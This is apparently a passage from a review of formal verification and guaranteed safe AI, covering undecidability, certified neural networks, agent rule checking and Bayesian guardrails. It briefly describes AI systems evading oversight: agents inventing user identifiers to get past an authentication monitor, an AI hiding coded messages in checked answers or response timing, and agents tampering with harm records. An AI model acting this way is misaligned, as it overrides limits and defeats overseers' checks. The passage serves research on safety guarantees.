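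The title is slightly wrong because "finite" should be "checkable". Pérez-Acle points out that a short formula can describe the safe programs exactly, although no procedure can apply it. The abstract includes the condition about evidence, and the introduction lists claims the paper does not make, including that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, problems came from programs built to defeat the checker and seldom from ordinary ones. An AI trying to get past a gatekeeper might build such programs, so the rarity of problems among ordinary programs is only partly reassuring.

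### Machines that halt

Even if no method can judge every program, engineers can choose to write programs that they know how to judge. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They first prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and stress the word "arbitrary". They then propose building systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that every system eventually halts.

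The constructive idea is sound, but the title claims too much for halting. A program can read a number $n$, run another program $T$ for $n$ steps, and give a harmful output only if $T$ has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but whether it ever gives a harmful output depends on whether $T$ ever stops, so that question is still undecidable. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem in their worked example because the inputs have a fixed length of $L$ bits, and a computer can in principle test all $2^L$ of them. The limit on input size is therefore essential, but neither the title nor the abstract mentions it.

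Testing every input is also rarely practical, as the paper admits. It gives $2^{80}$ as an example of a tractable number, but at a billion tests per second, one machine would need about 38 million years to run that many tests. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has more than $2^{80}$ possible prompts that are only five words or fragments long. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for every program, because any checker that is always right about whether a program misbehaves within $T$ steps must spend close to $T$ steps on some programs. For a machine with $m$ bits of memory, the relevant $T$ is $2^m$.

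The abstract claims that aligned systems can be built from aligned parts, but this holds only if the way of combining the parts preserves alignment. Melo and colleagues state this condition in the text, but they show only that halting is preserved when layers of a network are combined. Alignment may not be preserved. For example, if one program correctly calculates a drug dose in milligrams and another correctly dispenses that number of micrograms, the patient gets a thousandth of the prescribed dose.

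They also suggest a penalty that grows with running time, "mathematically guaranteeing eventual halting". The penalty guarantees halting only if the system maximises its reward and is able to stop, and nobody has established that trained machines meet both conditions.

Their most practical proposal is a filter. A "judge" program inspects each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default output that the judge accepts. If the model and the judge both halt, every output is guaranteed to satisfy the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty. A suitable default may not exist either. The insulin pump at the start could always default to a dose of zero, but that would kill a patient who depends on it. When a language model runs in a loop as an agent, a judge that inspects one output at a time can also miss a plan spread over many harmless-looking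 steps.

The paper's conclusion describes decidability as "not a solution for the alignment problem" and acknowledges that the work rephrases established theorems. Its title, however, became stronger between preprint and publication. The 2024 preprint had the same abstract but was titled *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, with "Machines that Halt" as a subtitle. The word "resolve" appeared in the title only when *Scientific Reports* published the paper.

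The paper gives a small example of the constructive approach. An image classifier is meant to output its confidence that a picture shows a cat, as a number between 0 and 1, but an unconstrained network may output 1.3. Adding a final step that clips the number to the allowed range fixes this, and a one-line proof shows that the output will be in range for every possible picture. The proof doesn't cover whether the output is accurate, so the classifier may still be 99% confident that a dog is a cat.

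## Verified neural networks and what "certified" covers

The proof for the clipped cat classifier covers every possible picture but guarantees only that the output is between 0 and 1. Most work on verifying neural networks tries to prove the more useful claim that small changes to an input can't change the network's answer. This matters because an attacker can often alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network gives it a different label.

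### One input and a distance

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network $\delta$-locally robust at an input $x$ if it gives the same label to every input $x'$ with

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta$$

The left-hand side is the largest change to any single number in the input, so in a picture every pixel may change at once, each by up to $\delta$.

Suppose a network reads two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with brightness between 0 and 1. It computes

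$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$$

and answers "cat" if $h_1 - h_2$ is positive. For the picture (0.6, 0.3) the difference is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, so the answer is "cat". If each pixel can move by 0.05, $h_1$ is at least $2 \times 0.55 - 0.35 = 0.75$ and $h_2$ is at most $0.65 + 0.35 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The difference is therefore at least 0.25, and the network is robust at this distance. No amount of testing could establish this, because the range contains infinitely many pictures.

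At a distance of 0.12, the same calculation only shows that the difference is at least −0.1, which doesn't settle whether the network is robust. An exact analysis shows that it is robust at every distance below 1/6. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which can't occur in the same picture, since one requires a dark first pixel and the other a bright one. Verifiers that use quick bounds are called incomplete, and they sometimes fail to certify a robust network. Complete verifiers always find the answer, but they can take a very long time.

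As with the clipped classifier, a robustness proof doesn't show that the label is right. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and with proven robustness at a stated distance.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ in the example is called a ReLU, and many networks consist largely of such units. Each unit is either on or off, and once every unit's state is fixed, the rest is ordinary linear algebra. But 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ on-off combinations. Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, postpones fixing each unit's state and often never has to fix it.

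"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes and take up less than 3 megabytes.

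| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| With the other aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
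| Six properties of single networks | 1 each | Four proved, one false, one without an answer in time |

Katz and colleagues report that the 35 failures were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The other false property confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table, which they expected retraining to fix. In both cases, people had to decide whether a violation was dangerous, because the proofs could not establish that.

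Reluplex also tested one network's local robustness at five inputs, using five distances from 0.01 to 0.1. Three inputs were robust at every distance. The other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05.

### A certificate with a probability attached

Exact methods could not handle networks big enough for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. Their method adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top label comes up with probability at least $p$, the answer can't change within a radius of

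$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.977$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$. Distance now means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many a little.

The abstract reports a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. The same classifier is right 67% of the time without any attack. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy is 12%.

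Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture. Because $p$ is estimated, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, and a million such certificates would be expected to include up to about 1,000 false ones. The 0.1% is the chance of an unlucky sample, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If a certificate is true, no attack within the radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

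The 49% comes from 500 test images, so the figure for the full test set could easily be four percentage points higher or lower. The abstract doesn't mention the sample or the 0.1%, but these omissions are minor.

More importantly, the theorem is about an ideal classifier that always returns the most common label. A real program has to estimate that label from a limited number of copies, and it abstains if the vote is too close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can make it abstain much more often, as Cohen and colleagues point out, and in a moving car abstaining may be as bad as a wrong answer.

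### What the tools could verify by 2026

Developers of verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108. Two developers built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code.

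Verification has improved greatly since Reluplex, which took about 110 hours to check its first property on 41 networks. The 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each property of each ACAS Xu network. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, although some of the problems for it allow only a single pixel to change. One set of problems uses two vision transformers, which are closer in design to today's language models, to label small pictures. They have at most 76,000 parameters each and label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

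For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks specifically to be easy to certify. These are the results for the standard-width versions, on two collections of small pictures:

| Pictures | Each pixel may change by | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 brightness levels out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% |

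Networks certified for a larger distance make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, raising the distance from 2 levels to 8 lowers ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points.

Researchers have also started certifying language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the predicted next word or word fragment stays the same when the model's input changes very slightly, using 50 samples at each distance from the original input. At a distance of 0.002, the method certified 40% of the samples. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, because a factor of 1.5 had let through false certificates. The larger factor produced no known false certificates in 450 checks. This is encouraging evidence, but the certificates aren't proofs because they depend on a factor chosen by testing.

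### A hundredth of a millimetre

The certified distances are small compared with everyday changes in camera images and microphone recordings. Brightening a whole picture by 9 levels out of 255 exceeds the largest distance in the table. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 levels. Cohen and colleagues' radius of 0.5 covers a change of 127 levels in one colour value, but only a third of a level per value if an attacker spreads the change evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

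Some of the competition's problems replace pixel changes with more realistic ones. MetaRoom covers small movements of a robot's camera indoors, typically limited to a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Another set of problems covers slanted handwriting, but a second neural network generates the slanted digits, so the proof applies to real handwriting only as far as that network imitates it well.

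The safeNLP problems concern text, and one of their two networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which EU law requires chatbots to disclose. The researchers reworded each question in several ways, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. A proof then shows that the network handles every point in the box correctly. Other wordings of the question may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the separate model that turns sentences into numbers.

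Certificates also apply to one input at a time, so each new image from a camera would need its own. Katz and colleagues defined a global version of robustness that covers all inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

### Computers round

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. With three significant digits, $(1 + 0.004) + 0.004$ gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away, while $1 + (0.004 + 0.004)$ gives 1.01. Two programs that run the same network can add numbers in a different order and produce slightly different outputs.

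Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make certificates false. They first adjusted the brightness of the original pictures. For some of the adjusted pictures, a complete verifier certified that no change within a certain distance would alter the label, but they found a picture within that distance that the running network labeled differently. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports false certificates for unaltered test pictures too.

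Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only where the network is almost undecided between two labels. Accidental changes probably rarely produce such cases, but people want certificates mainly as a defence against attackers, who look for them. Jia and Rinard therefore argue that a verifier that ignores rounding provides no guarantee against attackers. The problem can be fixed by adding a margin for rounding to every step of the proof, as some tools already do, or by using networks that compute with whole numbers.

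In their 2017 abstract, Katz and colleagues say that Reluplex handles networks "without making any simplifying assumptions", unlike earlier methods that assumed each ReLU was fixed on or off. In the body, they openly acknowledge a limitation that a reader of the abstract alone would not expect. They used rounded arithmetic for speed and added checks to keep the error small, but this "does not guarantee soundness".

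The competition has had to account for rounding in its rules. In earlier years, judges accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could score. Since 2026, a counterexample must violate the original property exactly, in one fixed version of the software, before it counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds.

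Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Another tool gave 955, many of them because of a last-minute bug. One entrant describes its own "property holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers would like tools to supply proofs that others can check, but they treat this as a long-term goal.

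### From good advice to a safe flight

The ACAS Xu properties specify what a network will advise in a given situation. They don't guarantee that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which also depends on the sensors, how quickly the aircraft turns, what the other aircraft does, and the advice a few seconds later. Katz and colleagues propose verifying collision avoidance itself in future work by combining their method with an earlier analysis of the aircraft's motion.

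A few of the competition's problems include the network's surroundings. In one set, a single network contains the controller, the moving system and a safety condition, and the tool has to show that a system starting anywhere in a safe region never leaves it. These systems have between two and six state variables. Another set concerns the stability of a small drone, but uses a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion instead of the drone itself. Such proofs cover much more than local robustness, but the drone proofs need a linking assumption that the model matches the real drone closely enough. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would extend this approach to far larger systems.

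### What the abstracts claim

Abstracts in this field are precise compared with those of the containment papers. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Katz and colleagues claim in their abstracts that a network is safe. Cohen's group gives the accuracy, the type of distance and the radius in one sentence. Katz's group claims to have proved "properties of networks" and calls the aircraft system a prototype.

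Later descriptions of the work, including some by the same researchers, are looser. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls Reluplex "sound and complete", which is true of the algorithm on paper but not of the program, which uses rounded arithmetic. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a follow-up from the Reluplex team, says they used it "to verify safety properties" of an ACAS Xu controller. This is a fair summary, but it omits which properties they checked and that some were false. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, goes further and describes formal methods as a way to "mathematically prove the correctness of an AI model's behaviour", which none of the proofs above does. The thesis's abstract is more careful and specifies that its collision tests took place in driving simulators.

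In aviation, "certified" means that a regulator has approved something, and Katz and colleagues use it in this sense when they write about "certified avionics hardware". In machine learning, a network can be called certified without approval from anyone. Writing "certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5" instead of "a certified classifier" avoids confusing the two meanings.

### Agents and the rules they are supposed to follow

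Language-model agents send emails, change files and spend money, so local robustness is rarely the property that matters. A more useful proof would show that an agent's plan obeys a rule, but someone must first translate the rule into a formal language. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of such methods and concluded that this translation is the bottleneck.

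Their main evidence is a benchmark in which models translate plain descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for stating a starting situation and goal. A computer could parse 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with special training got the meaning right in 34.2%.

For example, suppose a company requires an agent to get approval before it sends customer records to anyone. A faulty translation of this rule might be well formed but require only that the agent get approval at some point after sending the records. An agent that sends the records in the morning and gets approval in the afternoon breaks the company's rule, but a verifier using the faulty translation will correctly report that the plan complies with the translated rule. Dantas and colleagues call this "false assurance".

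These percentages call for caution because they come from a single benchmark, which tests planning problems and not safety rules, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence "Very Low", their lowest grade, and expect further studies to produce substantially different figures. Newer models may well translate much better, but a company would still need a way to check that its own rules had been translated correctly.

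Even a correct rule may apply only to single actions. In one study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of two small models in simulated customer service, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. The other tasks include any that the monitor stopped harmlessly, so they did not necessarily end in harm. But an agent can be almost useless even when a monitor blocks most of its unsafe actions.

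Agent-C, a system that steers the model towards a permitted action instead of only blocking a forbidden one, raised GPT-5's compliance with formal rules from 83.7% to 100% in retail and airline tasks. The model also completed slightly more of the tasks. Another tool checks fixed workflows of up to 5,000 steps in under a second, and 55% of the 18 workflows it examined failed a policy about human approval. It can't check plans that an agent makes while running, which is how most agents work.

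The review's abstract is unusually candid. It qualifies the striking numbers with "on one benchmark" and "in one study" and reports that seven of the nine main claims have the lowest certainty rating. Its opening claim, that "no system gives formally grounded, task-level safety guarantees" for agents' plans, is less careful. When the researchers repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten apparently eligible studies that the original search had missed, so the evidence supports "none of the 38 we reviewed" better than "no system".

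## Guaranteed safe AI and the meaning of a guarantee

A proof that an agent's plan obeys a rule is of limited use if nobody knows what the plan will do outside the computer. A research agenda called guaranteed safe AI tries to predict those effects with a mathematical model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the agenda. It contains definitions, examples and arguments but no theorem about any particular system. Nobody has yet used the approach to prove an advanced AI system safe.

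### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against the specification, assuming the world model is right.

The engineers in the opening insulin pump example proved only that the pump never exceeds a maximum dose. With a model of how the patient's body responds to food and insulin, they could try to prove that the patient's blood sugar stays in a healthy range, which would rule out a pump that never delivers insulin. The verifier can check each action the AI proposes before it takes effect, without analysing the AI itself.

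Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
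| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The word "guaranteed" covers a wide range of these levels. Under the paper's definition, a guarantee can be a proof, a probability bound, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable. But the paper later says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and an asymptotic guarantee alone reaches only level 6 or 7. A system could therefore meet the definition without any assurance about how it will behave within a given period.

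The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. The definition therefore includes the linking assumption, even though no verifier can confirm it.

Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

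$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose the pump makes one decision an hour, or 8,760 a year. If the model of the patient has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each hour, regardless of what happened in earlier hours, the pump has at least a 99.1% chance of being safe for the whole year. If the hourly limit is one in 10,000 instead, that lower bound falls to 42%.

The formula is valid only if $\varepsilon$ holds for the plan the AI actually chooses. As with the learned scores in Nayebi's framework, an AI that searches thousands of plans may well find one that passes the verifier only because the model is wrong about it.

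The abstract argues for "the necessity of this approach" and for the inadequacy of the main alternatives. But the body says that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to safety guarantees, since researchers might instead extract readable rules from a network and prove properties of those rules. It also recommends a portfolio that includes ordinary testing. The abstract calls the work a position paper, so few readers will mistake it for a proof, but the paper does not support the claim of "necessity".

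### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made a bolder version of the case a year earlier in *Provably safe systems: The only path to controllable AGI* (2023). They want powerful AI to consist of code that carries a proof of its own compliance, running on hardware that won't run anything else. They expect that this code will generally not be a neural network. An AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines.

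The abstract claims that this is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". If a guarantee means a mathematical proof, that claim is close to true by definition. The title leaves out "guarantees" and so makes a much stronger claim, that people can't control AGI in any other way.

Tegmark and Omohundro support the larger claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from them. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property cannot be proved, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AGI may find it.

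This argument holds for a single computer with an exact formal description. If no reachable state is unsafe, a list of all the reachable states is a proof. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory can have about $10^{301}$ states, so a proof may exist that nobody could write down. The lack of a known proof is therefore evidence of a flaw only if there is some reason to think that people would have found a proof if the system were safe. The argument also covers only the computer, but harm depends on how its outputs affect people.

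The paper repeats that an AI "can't do what's provably impossible", however intelligent it is, but an AI can do what a proof rules out if the proof relies on a false description of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to hardware for this reason, but those proofs would also depend on a physical model.

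Elsewhere, the paper is worded more carefully than its title. It says that its approach is "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk and "may be" the only guaranteed solution to the control problem. It also acknowledges that some of the components don't exist yet. People cite the title, which leaves out these qualifications.

### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson responded to both papers in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that bugs would not make the software fail, not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software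 would cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson adds that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus will do would require simulating years in the life of a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers could simulate only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the starting conditions, which are slow to collect. Google took years to map one millionth of a human brain.

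Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds doesn't oppose formal verification but thinks that many papers "substantially over-claim". On this view, proving a system safe relative to a world model only moves the problem to the linking assumption. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem, and also objects that today's neural networks are far too large for verification tools.

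Nora Ammann, another author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann largely agrees with them about the size of neural networks, but says that the approach checks the networks' outputs against a world model rather than trying to prove anything about the networks themselves. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's point about size, but it makes the guarantee depend on the world model.

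### Models that overestimate danger

Ammann replies that world models can be accurate without being exact. If a machine becomes dangerous at 60 degrees, a model doesn't need to predict its exact temperature, as long as it can show that the temperature will stay below 50. Specialists call such a model a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. It also requires less data about starting conditions, because it can cover a range of them.

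A sound model can be so cautious that it is useless. For example, a traffic model in which other drivers can do anything is sound, but no car on the road can provably avoid a crash in it. So the disagreement is about whether anyone can build models of complicated systems that are both sound and useful. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that this is feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration.

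Ammann gives the example of a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned to play entirely in simulation. The engineers could not model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs. Ammann considers this good enough for beating most people, although the robot won 13 of its 29 matches against human players in Google DeepMind's study. While a model that is right most of the time can be enough to win at table tennis, a guarantee requires one that never errs on the dangerous side, and Ammann acknowledges that the springs have no certified error bound.

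The virus example is closer to what a guarantee would need. Ammann argues that one can show a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and checking whether any pair would let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the kind of mistake an overapproximation is supposed to make.

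If the test worked, it would refute Dickson's claim that only a full simulation is enough. But it is sound only for harm that begins with a virus entering a human cell in this way. It doesn't cover another route Dickson had already mentioned, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, and it would also pass a virus that destroys wheat.

Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving DNA safe would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that the 2023 paper never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe for humans. Instead, a safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a machine can't produce any others. This proposal is sensible and seems achievable. But the paper says that AI would not make biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so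 Hatfield-Dodds had not misread it.

### Probabilities, short horizons and monitors

Dickson writes that advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and estimates. One can also prove that the chance of overheating is at most 1%, or that an estimate will approach the right answer given enough computing time. On this point, Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro much better than Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly includes probabilities. Another commenter likewise complained that Dickson's article treats the two proposals as essentially the same. But a 1% bound still holds only relative to a model, so it doesn't answer the objection about symbols. Ammann also concedes that if a method is right only in the limit, one can't trust its estimates along the way.

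Dickson also expects that any guarantee will hold only over short periods. Ammann replies that this can be enough if a simple backup controller is ready to take over. Suppose an advanced but unverified program drives a warehouse cart towards a wall, moving at most 2 metres per step, and the backup needs 3 metres to stop. The verifier can ignore how the program works and just check, before each step, that the cart will still be at least 3 metres from the wall afterwards. At 6 metres the program may continue, because the cart will have at least 4 metres left. At 4 metres the backup takes over, because another step by the program could leave only 2 metres, which is too short to stop.

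This works well when danger can be seen in advance and stopping is safe, but it helps much less when an action causes harm later. For example, a chatbot's advice may cause harm weeks after a conversation, when a backup controller can no longer retract the advice.

Both Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann propose monitoring for errors in the model itself. If observations differ from the model's predictions, the system switches to a safe mode. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" The objection is slightly unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. The main weakness of monitoring is that an accident may be the first sign of an error.

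An AI could also hide something harmful, such as a coded message to another AI, in an answer that passes every check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then choose only between giving that answer and refusing, so it can communicate at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that it might still send information through its response time.

The most important part of Ammann's reply may be its narrower scope. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed strategies for solving the AI safety problem "in general", including for systems more intelligent than people. Ammann describes an approach suited to areas that science already understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and it does not cover an AI capable of discovering new physics. Hatfield-Dodds complained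 that advocates point to closed, well-understood settings when asked whether the approach is feasible, but to the urgent need for guarantees about AI in general when asked why it matters. That criticism seems fair, although Hatfield-Dodds admits that different people often make the two arguments.

Dickson expected progress on proofs but doubted that AI would help soon enough with models and specifications. AI has since helped a great deal with writing proofs. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that the success rate at proving that existing code meets a specification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI wrote both the code and the proof, it succeeded in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the programming language. These figures don't measure progress on models or specifications.

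### A bound on harm

Unlike the two programmes, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems. It considers a guardrail that must approve or reject an agent's actions without knowing which theory of the world is true.

Suppose a laboratory AI plans to mix two chemicals, and there are three theories about the mixture, each with a starting, or prior, weight of 1/3. After some experiments, the weights change according to how well each theory predicted the results.

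| Theory | Weight after the experiments | Chance of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Heat-sensitive | 0.08 | 2% |
| Unstable | 0.02 | 60% |

If the "unstable" theory is true, the chance of an explosion is 60%, even though the weighted average is 1.45%, which may seem acceptable.

Bengio and colleagues therefore consult the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least likely and keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Call the remaining set $I^\alpha$, write $\tau^*$ for the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ for its prior weight. Proposition 4.5 states that if $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

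$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

for every proposed action $x$ and at every moment.

With $\alpha = 0.01$, all three theories stay in the set, and the bound on the chance of an explosion is 60%, which holds with probability at least $1 - 0.01/(1/3)$, or 97%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the "unstable" theory drops out and the bound falls to 2%, but the probability that it holds is only guaranteed to be at least 85%. A guardrail that rejects any action with a bound above 5% would stop the experiment in the first case and allow it in the second.

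The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, but the chance that its weight ever falls below a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share that nobody can expect to profit from, where a tenfold rise in the price corresponds to the theory's weight falling to a tenth. If the chance of that rise were more than one in ten, buyers could expect a profit.

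The paper has another bound for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It holds once there is enough data, but the proposition doesn't specify how much. Bengio and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic, and an agent's own actions usually violate it.

### If the truth is not on the list

Proposition 4.5 requires the true theory to have some prior weight. If the laboratory's thermometer is broken and none of the three theories allows for that, the condition fails and there is no guarantee. The designers of the early-warning station at Thule were in this position, because they had not considered that the moon might reflect their radar.

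Including more theories makes it more likely that the truth is among them, but weakens the bound. If the truth depends on ten yes-or-no facts and all combinations are equally likely at first, each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024. With 100 such facts, the weight is about $10^{-30}$, and $\alpha$ must be even smaller. The guardrail then has to account for almost every pessimistic theory that the evidence hasn't made extremely improbable.

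Evidence can quickly discredit a theory that makes wrong predictions, but it can't distinguish between theories that agree on everything observed so far and differ only about an untried action. If the action is harmless under one theory and deadly under another, a cautious system may reject it even when it is safe. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as their first open problem.

They also distinguish harm from *recorded* harm. Theories about the two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. If an agent learns to tamper with the records, the evidence will start to favour the theory about recorded harm. They suggest that an AI treat tampering as harmful and try to avoid the first instance of it.

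### Ten levers and an explosion

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has a known ten-digit binary code, and the machine has a hidden one. A lever's average reward is the number of positions where both codes have a one, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The agent has up to 25 turns to collect as much reward as possible. But if a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous.

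The researchers compared several guardrails over 10,000 games:

- With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little.
- With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent often died.
- With $\alpha$ in between, it performed much like a simple guardrail that uses the weighted average and has no guarantee. Sometimes it had both more deaths and less reward.

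There are 1,024 possible hidden codes, all equally likely at first, so the bound holds with probability at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.01$ this is −924%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A 90% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.0001. In simulations with large $\alpha$, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for safe actions. For actions with a real 50% chance of an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger.

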